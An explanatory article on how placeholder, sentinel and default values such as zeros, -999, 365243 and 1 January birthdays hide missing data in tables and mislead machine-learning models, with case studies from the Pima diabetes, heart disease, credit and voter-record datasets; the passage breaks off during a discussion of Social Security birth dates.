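# Placeholder and Default Values in Training Data: How They Mislead Models and How to Find Them

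## What placeholder and default values are, and why their errors are silent

A placeholder value is a value recorded in a dataset where the true value is unknown, does not apply or has not arrived yet. Hospitals, web shops and statistical offices all produce placeholders, usually for a sensible local reason. Problems start when someone else trains a machine-learning model on the records. The model learns to predict one column of a table (the label) from the other columns (the features), and it has only the recorded values to learn from.

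Take six invented patients at a clinic:

| Patient | Date of birth | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 March 1961 | 128 | 74 |
| B | 1 January 1958 | 141 | 82 |
| C | 30 August 1974 | 0 | 67 |
| D | 5 May 1949 | 135 | -999 |
| E | 19 November 1980 | | 91 |
| F | 1 January 1966 | 119 | 58 |

The clinic never learned B's date of birth, never measured C's or E's blood pressure, and never weighed D. F's birthday really is January 1.

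Suppose an analyst loads this table and computes averages. The program reads E's blank as a null, the database term for an empty cell (numerical software uses NaN, "not a number"), and leaves it out. It counts C's 0 as a measurement, so the mean blood pressure is 104.6, while the four real readings average 130.75. D's -999 lowers the mean weight to -104.5 kg, which is obvious in a printed summary, but the program prints no warning unless somebody has written a rule for it. The program also computes an age from B's date of birth. That age is wrong by an unknown amount, but B's row looks as sound as F's.

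### The terms

D's -999 is a sentinel value, a placeholder that somebody chose as a code for "missing". A default value is a placeholder that a form, program or rule supplies when nobody enters anything. B's 1 January is a default if the registration screen opened with that date already filled in. C's 0 could be either, and the table doesn't show which.

A disguised missing value is a missing value recorded as something the software accepts as real data. In the table above, B, C and D each have one, so a routine count of empty cells returns one when four values are missing.

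A sentinel doesn't hide missing data from software that recognizes it. Deephaven's *Null, NaN, and infinity values* describes database software that reserves -32768 as the null of its short integer type, and whose functions treat that number as null. If the raw number is exported to a program without this convention, it becomes a very low reading. Safe Software's training manual *Null Attributes* lists six ways in which data can represent "nothing", including a null, an empty value, -999 and zero. A blank can also stand for a real value. *Data Smells in Public Datasets*, a 2022 survey of recurring data-quality problems, describes yes/no columns in which people recorded only the "yes" and left the rest empty. It warns that a hasty analyst may drop or fill in those blanks, although each one is a real "no".

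Ronald Pearson named the problem in 2006, in *The Problem of Disguised Missing Data*. Hua and Pei (2007), in *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data*, defined it using two tables, the recorded table and a "truth table" of what the recorded one should contain. An entry is disguised missing if it is empty in the truth table but filled in the recorded one. "Truth" here means what a correct record would show. D has a weight, but nobody measured it, so the correct record is an empty cell.

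The most recent formal definition comes from Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*. For a row *t* and a column *a*, the stored value *t.a.v* is a disguised missing value if

*t.a.v* = M(⊥) ∧ *t.a.v* ∈ dom(*a*).

The symbol ⊥ stands for null, M links an entry in the database to its real-world counterpart, and dom(*a*) is the set of values that the column permits. In other words, the column permits the stored value, but the true entry is null. Their example is an employee who supplied no tax number when hired but is recorded with the number 12 345 678 901. This number has the right format and satisfies the rule against empty cells.

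Under the second condition, D's -999 is a disguised missing value if the weight column accepts any integer. If the database restricts weights to, say, 0 to 500, Bhadauria and colleagues class it as a different error, a domain constraint violation. In 2018, Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues also counted out-of-range codes as disguised missing values in *FAHES*, a program for detecting them. Their broader usage suits training data better because a plain CSV file doesn't define which values a column permits.

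### Where placeholders come from

Mandatory fields are the most obvious cause of placeholder values, because people have to enter something even when they don't know the answer. A data standard can build in a placeholder for this purpose, as OMOP does. OMOP is a common layout for health records, maintained by the OHDSI network. In the OHDSI forum thread *Mandatory fields in the PERSON table*, one reply says of the race field: "You can put 0 in there, which means Unknown. But not null." The year of birth field allows neither an unknown value nor a null, and the convention is to exclude patients whose age is unknown.

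Drop-down lists also produce false values, because choosing the first item is the quickest way past a question. Hua and Pei give the example of customers who do not want to disclose their birthday and pick 1 January, the top entry in both the month and day lists. Belen and Taskaya Temizel (2013) point out in *A Framework to Detect Disguised Missing Data* that many people appear to come from Alabama for the same reason, since it is the first American state in the alphabet. Qahtan and colleagues mention two other causes. Hospitals sometimes open a patient's record before the insurance number is available, and some people type a fake value because the form rejects the correct one.

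Software can produce placeholders without anyone entering them. Many systems store a date as a count from a fixed starting point, often 1 January 1970, so an empty date that is converted to zero comes back as that day. In *Losing NA/Null values when converting Spatial DataFrame to FeatureSet*, GB_MattPanunto_GISS (2024), a user of Esri's mapping software, reports that after an update, one conversion replaced every null with 0, 0.0 or 01/01/1970, depending on the column's type. In a bug record, Esri (2024) lists an export that turned empty dates into 30 December 1899.

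File conversion also replaces nulls with ordinary values whenever the new format has no way to store a null. The shapefile, a widely used map format, has this limitation. Esri's *Geoprocessing considerations for shapefile output* explains that most tools write 0 for a missing number and a single space for missing text, and that the software then cannot distinguish these replacements from legitimate values. Some of these conversions are deliberate, while others are bugs that can go unfixed. Esri (2018) recorded a bug that turns nulls in a CSV file's numeric column into zeros, and marked it "Will Not Be Addressed". One user, Todd_Plank, set a column's default to 123 as a test and exported a layer in which every record was empty. Every record came out as 123, without a warning.

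In Protocol Buffers, a format programs use to exchange structured data, some numeric fields don't record whether a sender set them. According to Protocol Buffers' *Application Note*, a 0 in such a field may mean that the sender set it to 0, that someone cleared it, or that no one ever set it. The documentation recommends a setting that records whether the field was set.

Joins are a related case. A join matches the rows of two tables, such as patients and laboratory results. A patient without a matching row gets nulls, which analysts often fill with zeros, and this changes the meaning. McGregor complained on Esri's forum about this problem in a tool that reshapes a table of chemical samples. A null meant that nobody had sampled for that chemical on that date, while the tool's 0 meant that somebody had sampled and found none.

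De-identification, the removal of details that could identify a person, often replaces a birth date with an age band. The OHDSI thread advises making up a birth year that fits the band. Capped values lose information only at one end. A scale that reads no higher than 200 kg shows 200 for everyone heavier, so a 200 in the file may mean "200 or more".

### Inside and outside the plausible range

Qahtan and colleagues sort the disguised missing values that a program might detect into five kinds. Four stand out from the rest of their column: values out of range, extreme values such as an age of 1000, strings of repeated or neighboring keys such as 5555555555, and values of the wrong type. The fifth is valid values that occur often and at random within the column's normal range. They also checked 100 tables from public repositories by hand and found disguised missing values in more than half,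 so the problem is common. They counted affected tables, so the result doesn't show what share of cells was affected.

A placeholder outside the plausible range is usually easy to spot. No adult weighs -999 kg, so one rule can remove every -999 from a weight column without removing any real values. But no fixed list of codes covers every such placeholder, because people can invent too many variants, as *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025) notes.

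When a placeholder falls within the range of valid values, no cut-off can separate the false entries from the true ones, because both hold the same value. About one person in 365 has a birthday on 1 January, so a table of 10,000 patients should contain about 27 of them. If it contains 300, roughly 270 are placeholders, but the date column doesn't show which ones. Even this inference requires a repeated value and some knowledge of how often it should occur. Bhadauria and colleagues judge detection extremely difficult or impossible when a placeholder occurs only a few times and fits the column's distribution. Hua and Pei identify the worst case, in which people fill each missing entry with a value chosen independently at random from the permitted ones.

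Well-meant rules for filling in missing dates can make default values harder to spot. An older OMOP rule, in Vanderbilt's *OMOP Common Data Model Documentation*, sets the birth date to 1 January when only the year is known. The OHDSI (2021) convention instead uses the date of the patient's earliest record in the birth year, or 15 June if there is none. *addDateOfBirth*, a function for the same data model, sets a missing day and month to 1 by default. Two hospitals following different versions of the standard can therefore give different birthdays to the same kind of patient. Dates taken from the earliest record also vary between patients, so counting repeated dates may not reveal them.

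### Three missingness mechanisms

A missingness mechanism is what determines which values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three, and their names are easy to misread.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the gaps have nothing to do with the data. The battery of a blood-pressure cuff dies on a random afternoon.
- Missing at random (MAR): the gaps depend only on facts that the table does contain. The clinic skips the blood-pressure reading for patients under 40, and everybody's age is on record.
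- Missing not at random (MNAR): the gaps depend on the missing value itself. The heaviest patients decline to step on the scale.

*ReMasker* (2023), a paper on filling gaps in tables, defines these terms formally. Let **x** be a complete row and **m** the pattern of missing cells in it. Under MCAR, p(**m**|**x**) = p(**m**|**x′**) for any two rows **x** and **x′**, so every row has the same chance of every pattern. Under MAR, the equation has to hold only when the two rows agree on their observed values. MNAR covers all other cases. Values can therefore be missing "at random" in the MAR sense and still follow a systematic rule, as they do under the clinic's age rule.

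A placeholder can carry information about why the real value is missing. Vision Health's *Date of Birth*, from the help pages of a British records program for family doctors, tells staff to enter 1 January for patients who know only their year of birth, and adds that this applies to many patients from certain cultural groups. In those records, the date therefore carries unintended information about patients' backgrounds.

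Experiments often leave out unmarked, in-range defaults that follow a pattern. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) describes tests in which researchers removed values completely at random and marked the gaps with hand-picked codes outside each column's usual range. That is the mildest combination, so the results are little guide to the effects of an in-range default that follows a pattern. The training tables for *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a prediction model for tables, simulate harder gaps by including columns that lose the upper or lower tail of their own values, which is an MNAR pattern. The model receives each gap as a NaN, though, so this training prepares it for marked gaps, and it would still receive C's 0 as a blood pressure reading.

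### Why nothing gives a warning

A silent error is one that doesn't stop the program or raise a warning, and doesn't necessarily lower the test score. Suppose the clinic's table has 10,000 rows, and 1,200 of them record a blood pressure of 0 because nobody took a reading.

The zeros pass the first checks, which run when the data is loaded, because they are integers and leave no cells empty. Built-in searches for missing values look for nulls, so they find none. A check on the plausible range would catch these zeros if somebody had written one, but no such check would catch B's birthday.

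Unlike a placeholder, a blank entry usually stops training with an error. *Imputation of missing values*, from the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that most of the library's models assume every entry is a meaningful number, so they cannot train directly on incomplete data. Replacing the blank with a 0 removes the error, but the true value is still missing. A developer can instead use imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate such as the column's median. This is best combined with a missingness indicator, an extra column that records whether each value was observed. Without the indicator, the median becomes another placeholder for whoever receives the file next. The library's tools can also treat a code such as -1 as missing, but only if the user knows about the code and declares it.

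Then comes training. The program adjusts the model *f* to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its predictions fall from the recorded labels:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(*f*(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ holds the features of row *i*, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. No term in the formula depends on whether xᵢ is true. Training fits *f* to the whole table, including the zeros, and the loss falls as it would with clean data. It may fall further if nurses skip the reading mostly in emergencies, because a 0 then helps predict which patients will do badly. The model has then learned a spurious rule, a pattern that predicts well because of how staff recorded the data rather than because of the patients' blood pressure.

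The last safeguard is the test set, the rows that the developer holds back to score the finished model. A random fifth of the table is 2,000 rows. Since 12% of all rows have the false 0, about 240 of the test rows will have it too, typically give or take 13. The training and test rows have the same fault at nearly the same rate, so a rule that relies on the zeros improves the score on both. If the label column also contains defaults, some of the test answers are wrong. A random split shows only how the model does on more records of the same kind. The score reveals the rule only after a missingness shift, a change between training and use in which values are missing or how often. This can happen when the model moves to a clinic whose software leaves blanks.

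*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) bases its motivating example on a real outage at Google, which ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* retells. A model trained every day on the previous day's queries. A program that fetched one of the features began to fail on part of the data and returned the error code -1 instead of the value. Because -1 was a valid value for an integer feature, everything looked normal while the model was in use. The same records later became training data, error codes included. Part of the difficulty was the separation between the people who supplied the data and the people who used it. Since nothing in the number itself marks it as an error code, data provenance is meant to bridge that separation by recording where each value came from and what happened to it.

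## Known placeholder values in widely used tables

Some public tables turn up again and again in courses, benchmarks and research papers, and several of them contain placeholders. Most people download them from Kaggle, a site for sharing data and running prediction contests, or from the repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). These are the cases to check first:

| Table | Column | Stored value | Rows | Meaning | Documentation |
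|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes (768 women) | Glucose; blood pressure; skin thickness; insulin; BMI | 0 | 5; 35; 227; 374; 11 | No measurement | The released file has zeros and no empty cells |
| Combined heart disease (918 patients) | Cholesterol | 0 | 172 | No measurement | The original code for "missing" is -9, not 0 |
| Heart disease, Kaggle copy (303 patients) | ca (major vessels); thal (scan result) | 4; 0 | 5; 2 | Missing in the original | The original allows 0 to 3 for ca, and 3, 6 or 7 for thal |
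| Home Credit loans (307,511 applications) | Days employed | 365243 | 55,374 | No current job | The lender explained the number on the contest forum |
| FICO HELOC credit lines (10,459 applicants) | Most of the 23 features | -7, -8, -9 | 588 have -9 in every feature | Three different reasons for having no number | The data dictionary defines all three |
| Adult census income (32,561 people) | Type of employer, occupation, native country | ? | 2,399 | Unknown | The notes define the question mark |

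### Pima diabetes

The Pima Indians Diabetes Database holds measurements for 768 women of Pima heritage, all at least 21 years old. Models use eight columns to predict which of them had diabetes. A 0 isn't a believable measurement of glucose, diastolic blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin or body mass index (BMI). But 0 is an ordinary value in the column that counts pregnancies, so replacing every 0 in the table with a blank would destroy real data.

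*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts in the table above, which total 652 false zeros across 376 rows. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna, 2024) gives the same counts as percentages, from 48.70% of the insulin values down to 0.65% of the glucose values. Dropping every row with a missing reading leaves only 392 women.

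The gaps are also heavily clustered in the same rows. Only 376 rows have any gaps, and insulin is missing in 374 of them. If the gaps had fallen independently in each column, about 509 rows would have at least one. Perhaps the staff skipped several measurements at the same visit. The counts don't show why the measurements are missing, or whether the reason was related to the women's health.

Published counts of the zeros differ. *A remote healthcare monitoring framework for diabetes prediction using machine learning* (Ramesh, Aburukba and Sagahyroon, 2021) lists only 140 for insulin, along with 192 for skin thickness and 28 for blood pressure. Its five figures add up to 376, the number of incomplete rows, so someone apparently counted each row once, under the first column with a zero, in the order glucose, BMI, blood pressure, skin thickness and insulin. If so, 140 is the number of women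 missing only an insulin value, and the count omits the other 234 missing insulin values.

This changes the apparent share of missing values in the insulin column from 49% to 18%. Ramesh and colleagues replaced the zeros with estimates that a decision tree made from the other columns, then ranked the features in three ways. Insulin came first in one ranking and second in another. If they replaced every zero, about half of the insulin values were estimates based on glucose, BMI and the other columns.

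Other papers make smaller errors. Maniruzzaman, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning*, agree on insulin but count 27 zeros in BMI, and they fill the gaps with separate medians for women with and without diabetes. Thakur, Gera and colleagues (2023), in *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models*, list zeros in only three columns, which together hold 51 of the 652 placeholder zeros. Sirocchi and colleagues give the right percentages but list age instead of BMI among the columns that contain zeros, although everyone in the table is at least 21.

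| Paper | Glucose | Blood pressure | Skin thickness | Insulin | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 5 | 35 | 227 | 374 | 11 |
| Maniruzzaman and colleagues | 5 | 35 | 227 | 374 | 27 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 5 | 28 | 192 | 140 | 11 |
| Thakur and colleagues | 5 | 35 | not listed | not listed | 11 |

Two of these papers also reverse the diabetes label. In the dataset, 268 women have diabetes and 500 don't. Ramesh and colleagues give 500 as the number with diabetes. Maniruzzaman and colleagues give the correct numbers in their text but swap them in their table of patient characteristics. These are probably writing errors, since neither paper describes changing the data, but they show how easily people can mix up the meaning of a 0/1 label when copying it from one document to another.

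Papers from 2026 treat the zeros as missing, though not all in the same way. Garcia and colleagues try two methods. In one, they fill each gap with the column's mean so that they can compare their results with earlier papers. In the other, they leave the gap open. Their model first turns every measurement into a yes or no (is glucose above a certain threshold?) and then multiplies one probability per measurement:

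P(x_obs | C) = ∏ pᵢ^xᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ), taken over the observed measurements only.

Here C is the diagnosis, xᵢ is 1 if measurement *i* is above its threshold, and pᵢ is the share of patients with diagnosis C who are above that threshold. For a woman without an insulin reading, the model leaves out the insulin factor. This works because the model treats the measurements as independent once the diagnosis is known.

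Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2026) write in the data description of *A copula based supervised filter for feature selection* that the file has no missing values and that its zeros "are not NA placeholders", but in their methods they treat the zeros in all five columns as missing. The data description may only mean that the file contains the digit 0 rather than the letters NA, which is true, but a reader who stops there will take the zeros for measurements.

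Aich and colleagues say they convert zeros to blanks "in the training split only", calculate the medians there, and use them to fill in both the training and the test rows. Taking the medians from the training rows alone is good practice, but the zeros in the test rows also have to become blanks, because a program that fills blanks leaves a 0 untouched. If they followed their description exactly, they trained the model on rows with medians in place of the zeros and tested it on rows that still had zeros. More likely they left out a step when writing it up. Anyone who copies the procedure should check that it converts the zeros in the test rows too.

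### The heart disease files

The heart disease data come from four hospitals. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), the documentation that accompanied the files, describes 76 columns, of which researchers normally use 14. The diagnosis runs from 0 (no disease) to 4, and most people group 1 through 4 together. Missing values have the code -9. Aha also replaced every patient's social security number with 0 and every last name with "name", two harmless placeholders that he documented.

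The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists its heart disease data as having missing values. The 1988 documentation gives -9 as the placeholder, but cholesterol has a second, undocumented one, 0. Most people encounter these zeros in a combined table. Siddhartha (2020), in *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)*, merged the four hospitals' files with a fifth heart dataset, Statlog, into 1,190 rows. The 918-row table now on Kaggle is apparently the same collection without its repeated rows. Garcia and colleagues found a cholesterol of 0 in 172 of those 918 rows, none of which an analyst would find by searching for -9.

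None of the zeros come from Cleveland, where the lowest cholesterol is 126 according to KEEL's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set*. In the original files, every one of the 123 Swiss patients has a 0, and the remaining 49 are from Long Beach. Anyone who wants to verify this can use the copy on Hugging Face, which keeps the four hospitals' files separate. Combined with the diagnoses in Aha's documentation, the zeros look like this:

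| Hospital | Patients | With heart disease | Share | Cholesterol of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | 139 | 45.9% | 0 |
| Hungary | 294 | 106 | 36.1% | 0 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 115 | 93.5% | 123 |
| Long Beach | 200 | 149 | 74.5% | 49 |
| All four | 920 | 509 | 55.3% | 172 |

The rule "zero cholesterol means heart disease" is right for 115 of the 123 Swiss patients. It is also right for about 37 of the 49 Long Beach patients with a 0, if they were ill as often as the rest of that hospital's patients. Together, that is about 152 out of 172, or 88%. Among everybody else in the four files, only about 48% have the disease. So a model can gain a lot of accuracy from this rule, even on a random test set.

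The rule has no medical basis. A 0 mostly indicates that the patient came from the Swiss hospital, where nearly everyone in the file was ill. Within the Swiss file, it has no predictive value, since every patient has it. High cholesterol is a risk factor for heart disease, but the zeros put 172 mostly ill people at the bottom of the scale, which pushes a simple model toward treating low cholesterol as the sign of risk.

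Garcia and colleagues replaced each cholesterol value of 0 with the median of the other values. They then removed rows with a cholesterol outside 100 to 450 or a resting blood pressure below 80, which left 908 rows. Applying the range check first would have removed all 172 patients with a 0, including everyone from the Swiss hospital. Replacing the zeros first kept these patients, but nearly a fifth of the table now has the same invented cholesterol value, and most of these people are ill.

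OpenML, another data-sharing site, lists 0 missing values for its copy of the Swiss file, *heart-switzerland* (Pfisterer, 2015). This is surprising because *Coronary Artery Disease Detection Using a Fuzzy-Boosting PSO Approach* (Ghadiri Hedeshi and Saniee Abadeh, 2014) notes that the Swiss file has more missing values than any of the other three.

The copy has 12 of the 13 predictors. Judging by the column order, the missing one is cholesterol, perhaps because software dropped a column that held only zeros. The columns for high fasting blood sugar and chest pain during exercise record yes/no answers, but each has three values. The columns for the resting electrocardiogram, the slope of the exercise reading and thal should each have three values, but have four. The extra value in each column is probably the old mark for "missing", now treated as an ordinary category.

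Something similar seems to have happened to the measurements. According to OpenML's statistics, the highest average of any numeric column is 55.32, which fits the patients' age but is too low for resting blood pressure in mmHg. Apparently a program read the columns that contained missing-value markers as text, listed the different entries, and replaced each one with its position in the list. This would also explain one user's complaint on the OpenML page that the diagnosis runs from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4. The page lists 170 runs in which people tested classification models on this table.

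### The 303-row Kaggle copy

The Cleveland file is the most popular of the four, and many people know it only from a 303-row copy on Kaggle. The UCI original also has 303 rows, but six of them have missing values, all in ca (the number of major vessels visible on an X-ray) or thal (the result of a heart scan). KEEL lists 297 complete rows, which matches. The Kaggle copy has no blanks, so whoever prepared it must have filled the gaps with something.

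Kaggle users have found the placeholders that replaced missing values in a copy of the Cleveland heart disease data. In five rows ca is 4, although the original only goes up to 3, and in two rows thal is 0, which isn't one of the original codes. That makes seven rows, but only six rows in the original have missing values. The extra row may be a repeat, because the copy also contains two identical rows.

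The diagnosis appears to be reversed as well. In Aha's documentation, 164 Cleveland patients are free of heart disease and 139 have it. Papers that use the Kaggle copy have 138 without the disease and 165 with it. If the label had kept its meaning, at least 26 healthy patients would have to have been recorded as ill. If 0 and 1 were swapped, the counts differ by only one patient, and the identical rows could explain that difference. If a second copy of a healthy patient's row replaced an ill patient's row, there would be 165 healthy patients and 138 ill ones, and swapping the labels would give the Kaggle figures. The totals don't prove this, but it is hard to think of another simple explanation. A row-by-row comparison with the UCI file would settle it.

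Reversed labels are very hard to detect from test results. A model trained on them learns to classify healthy people as ill, and the test labels are reversed too, so accuracy and AUC (the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one) don't change. Sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) swap values, which nobody will notice if the two are similar. But when somebody applies the model to a real patient, they will read "high risk" where it should be "low risk".

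Papers still use this file as if it were clean. Absar, Das and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction*, took it from Kaggle, counted 138 healthy and 165 ill patients, and reported no missing data. They also used a 1,025-row Kaggle table, which they describe as the four hospitals' data combined, again with no missing values. But the four hospitals have only 920 patients in total, so if the description is right, at least 105 rows must be repeats. Two of their models reached 100% accuracy on this table. Repeated rows would make that easy, since a model could be tested on the same patients it was trained on.

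Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, are more careful but still miss problems in the file. Their data-quality audit found no missing values. They noted that the raw Cleveland file is known to have some, and concluded that they had a cleaned version. They also found the pair of identical rows, repeated their analysis without one of them, and saw almost no difference. However, they took the label at face value, with 165 patients as positive, and their account of the audit does not mention impossible codes in ca or thal.

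Their best models have an AUC of about 0.91. The predictions depend most on ca, thal and the type of chest pain, and ca and thal are the columns with recoded missing values. Only six or seven of the 303 rows have such values, so the effect on the score is probably small. The reversed label is a bigger problem because it changes the meaning of every prediction. Mohiuddin and colleagues write that their results need confirmation in other groups of patients before anyone uses the models. Testing the models on correctly labeled data from a hospital would expose the reversal.

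### Credit data

Home Credit, a consumer lender, released 307,511 loan applications for a Kaggle contest in 2018. One column records when the applicant started their current job, in days relative to the application date, so -1000 means about three years earlier. In 55,374 rows (18%), the value is 365243, which would mean the job starts almost exactly 1,000 years after the application. The lender explained on the contest forum that this number stands for infinity and that participants could treat it as missing. Nearly all applicants with this value are pensioners.

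Home Credit knew that these people had no current job, so the question didn't apply to them and "missing" isn't quite the right word. Converting the code to a blank and filling in the median gives tens of thousands of pensioners a job they don't have. Leaving the code in place isn't safe either, because these rows alone add about 180 years to the column's average.

The credit-scoring company FICO handled the same difficulty more openly in the data for a 2018 contest on explainable models. The table covers 10,459 people who applied for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), a loan secured on their house. FICO's data dictionary defines three codes: -9 means that there is no credit bureau record or that no investigation was made, -8 means that the record has no usable accounts or inquiries, and -7 means that the condition the feature measures never occurred. In 588 rows, every feature is -9,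 so the only information a model gets from the features is that a record is absent.

The -7 code is the most misleading of the three because it often indicates a good record. One column gives the number of months since the applicant last fell behind on a payment, so a 1 is a bad sign and a 90 is a fairly good one. Applicants who never fell behind have a -7, which is the best possible answer. But a model that treats the column as ordinary numbers places them just below 1, next to applicants who missed a payment last month. Merging the three codes into one blank avoids this mistake but wrongly groups people who have a spotless record with people who have no record.

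### How common such codes are

*Data Smells in Public Datasets* is the closest thing to a systematic check of popular Kaggle tables. Its sample is 25 datasets near the top of Kaggle's list by number of votes, all of them CSV files smaller than 1 GB with mostly numbers and categories. One researcher went through every table by hand, twice, and a second reviewed the resulting list of 14 recurring problems. Three of the 14 concern missing values:

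- Ordinary nulls, in 11 datasets. In a table of San Francisco building permits, for instance, several date columns are half empty.
- A special code for "missing", in one dataset. This is the question mark in the Adult census table.
- Blanks that stand for "no", also in one dataset. These are two columns of the building permits table, both 90% empty.

The question marks in the Adult file have spaces around them, so a program that looks for values exactly equal to "?" will miss them.

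The Kaggle survey found special codes in one dataset in 25, while Qahtan and colleagues found disguised missing values in more than half of the tables they checked. Different samples may explain part of this gap, but different methods probably explain more. The Kaggle survey relied on documentation, summary statistics, a count of missing values, a search for duplicates and the correlations between columns. It did not search for outliers or examine how the values in a column are distributed, on the grounds that such findings apply only to one dataset. Those steps are the most likely to reveal a ca of 4 or many identical cholesterol values.

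The sample includes a 302-row Kaggle copy of the heart disease data. The survey lists it among the datasets with duplicate rows, but not among those with special codes for missing values. The survey also cites it as an example of poor documentation, because nothing on Kaggle explained which sex was 0 and which was 1. Aha's 1988 file specifies that 1 is male, and also lists the permitted values of ca and thal and the number of patients with the disease.

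## Default dates, places, names and filler text

Placeholders in dates, places, names and text often pass for real entries. A placeholder date of birth can also join one person's data to another's, because many organizations use the date of birth to decide whether two records belong to the same person.

### Empty dates that turn into 1 January 1970

Pega's *Empty date fields default to 01/01/1970* (2018), a support note from a maker of business software, explains how to reproduce this error. A service that takes in a date and returns one will return 1970-01-01 when sent a blank. The fix is to install a patch, change two settings, and switch the field's type from date-and-time to date. A customer who installs only the patch will probably keep getting the false date. The fix does not correct false dates that another system has already saved.

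The same placeholder can also appear as 31 December 1969. The count starts at midnight in Greenwich, when it was still the previous evening in the United States, so a program that converts the zero to American local time gives the earlier date.

How easily people notice a default date depends on the column. A 1970 order date is clearly wrong for a company founded in 2010, but a 1970 date of birth is plausible because it would put the customer in their mid-fifties.

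### Birthdays on the first of the month

The United States has no national voter number, so researchers checking whether people vote twice have to look for records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2017) did this with 124,942,824 records of votes cast in the 2012 presidential election, from the data company TargetSmart.

In 17,320,068 of the records (14%), the voter's birthday was the first of a month. Twelve days a year are firsts, so the expected share is about 3.3%, or 4.1 million records. In the published version, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) cite the political scientist Michael McDonald, who noted that election officials sometimes use such dates to mark missing information. If the whole excess comes from placeholders, there are roughly 13.7 million of them. About 1.5 million records had no date of birth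 at all, so placeholders would account for around nine in ten missing birth dates.

Some defaults fell on days other than the first of the month. Goel and colleagues also found too many birthdays on 26 March in Wisconsin and New Hampshire, on 5 June in Idaho, and throughout January in Hawaii, but they don't know why.

Placeholders can create false matches between records. Suppose 100 different people have the same name and year of birth. They form 4,950 pairs, and if birthdays are spread evenly over the year, about 14 pairs will share a birthday by chance. Now suppose 10 of the 100 have a recorded birthday of 1 January because nobody knew the real one. Those 10 people form 45 matching pairs among themselves, which raises the total to about 58.

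For each combination of name and birth year, Goel and colleagues estimate the number of double voters as

k̂ = (M − C(N, 2) · Σpᵢ²) / (1 − Σpᵢ²).

Here N is the number of records, M is the number of pairs with the same birthday, C(N, 2) is the number of possible pairs, and pᵢ is the probability of being born on day *i*. Σpᵢ² is the chance that two different people share a birthday. The formula subtracts the expected number of coincidental matches from M and counts the rest as people who voted twice. In the example, with an even spread of birthdays, it gives about 45 double voters even though nobody voted twice.

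The real file behaved in much the same way:

| Records | Assumed birthdays | Matching pairs | Estimated double votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 124.9 million | Equally likely on every day | 2,892,574 | 1,953,393 |
| All 124.9 million | Frequencies estimated from the file | 2,892,574 | 379,932 |
| 104.2 million, without first-of-month birthdays and seven states | Frequencies estimated from the file | 728,410 | 19,977 |

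Dropping 17% of the records removed 75% of the matching pairs. Dropping the same number of ordinary records would have removed only about 30%. Scaling the last row up to the whole electorate gives around 30,000 double votes.

The middle row is much lower than the first because the model's birthday frequencies came from the file, spikes included, so it predicted many coincidences on the first of the month. The figure is still far higher than for the cleaned data, probably in part because some states have many more placeholders than others, while the model uses the same frequencies everywhere. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because Goel and colleagues say they wrote their equations knowing they would drop these records and would have written them differently to keep them.

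They dropped the seven states because of a related error. In Mississippi, the 2017 version found 7,430 cases in which two voters at the same address shared a full name and a date of birth. Most of these pairs had different middle names or suffixes such as "Jr.", so they were probably parents and children wrongly recorded with the same birth date. Some states don't release full birth dates, and TargetSmart fills the gaps from commercial sources, which supplied more than half of the dates in four of the seven states. Filling the gaps may have given some people a relative's birth date.

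The published estimate of 33,346 double votes, about one in 4,000, may be too high. If officials wrongly marked 1.3% of registrations as having voted, those errors would account for nearly all of the estimate.

Election officials have also matched records by name and date of birth. The Interstate Crosscheck Program compared the voter rolls of 15 states this way in 2012 and reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters". Goel and colleagues obtained Iowa's part of the list, along with whether the last four digits of each pair's Social Security numbers matched. Both numbers were available for 34,900 pairs, and in 8,913 (26%) the digits differed, so the records almost certainly belonged to two people. Among the pairs in which both registrations had a recorded vote, 1,476 had different digits and 7 had the same digits. Some of these false matches are coincidences rather than the result of placeholders,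 and the data don't separate the two.

Removing duplicates from a training table by name and date of birth relies on the same rule, and may delete real people's records. It also misses a genuine match if one file has the true date and another has a placeholder. In a simulation by Goel and colleagues, errors in 1% of birth dates lowered the estimate of double votes by 2.2% to 2.5%.

### The 150-year-olds in Social Security records

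On 11 February 2025 Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was looking for spending to cut, described what his team had found at the Social Security Administration: "We've got people in there that are 150 years old." Within days, people on social media were attributing these ages to a default date.

Jacobson (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, summarizes an argument that missing birth dates could make people in Social Security records appear to be 150 years old in 2025. According to this argument, the international date standard ISO 8601 replaces a missing date with 20 May 1875, the day of a conference on the meter in Paris. Experts on Social Security told Jacobson that this was plausible. FlowingData (2025) quotes a similar account from Wired, which blamed the old programming language COBOL for having no date type, but adds that this was only one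 possibility.

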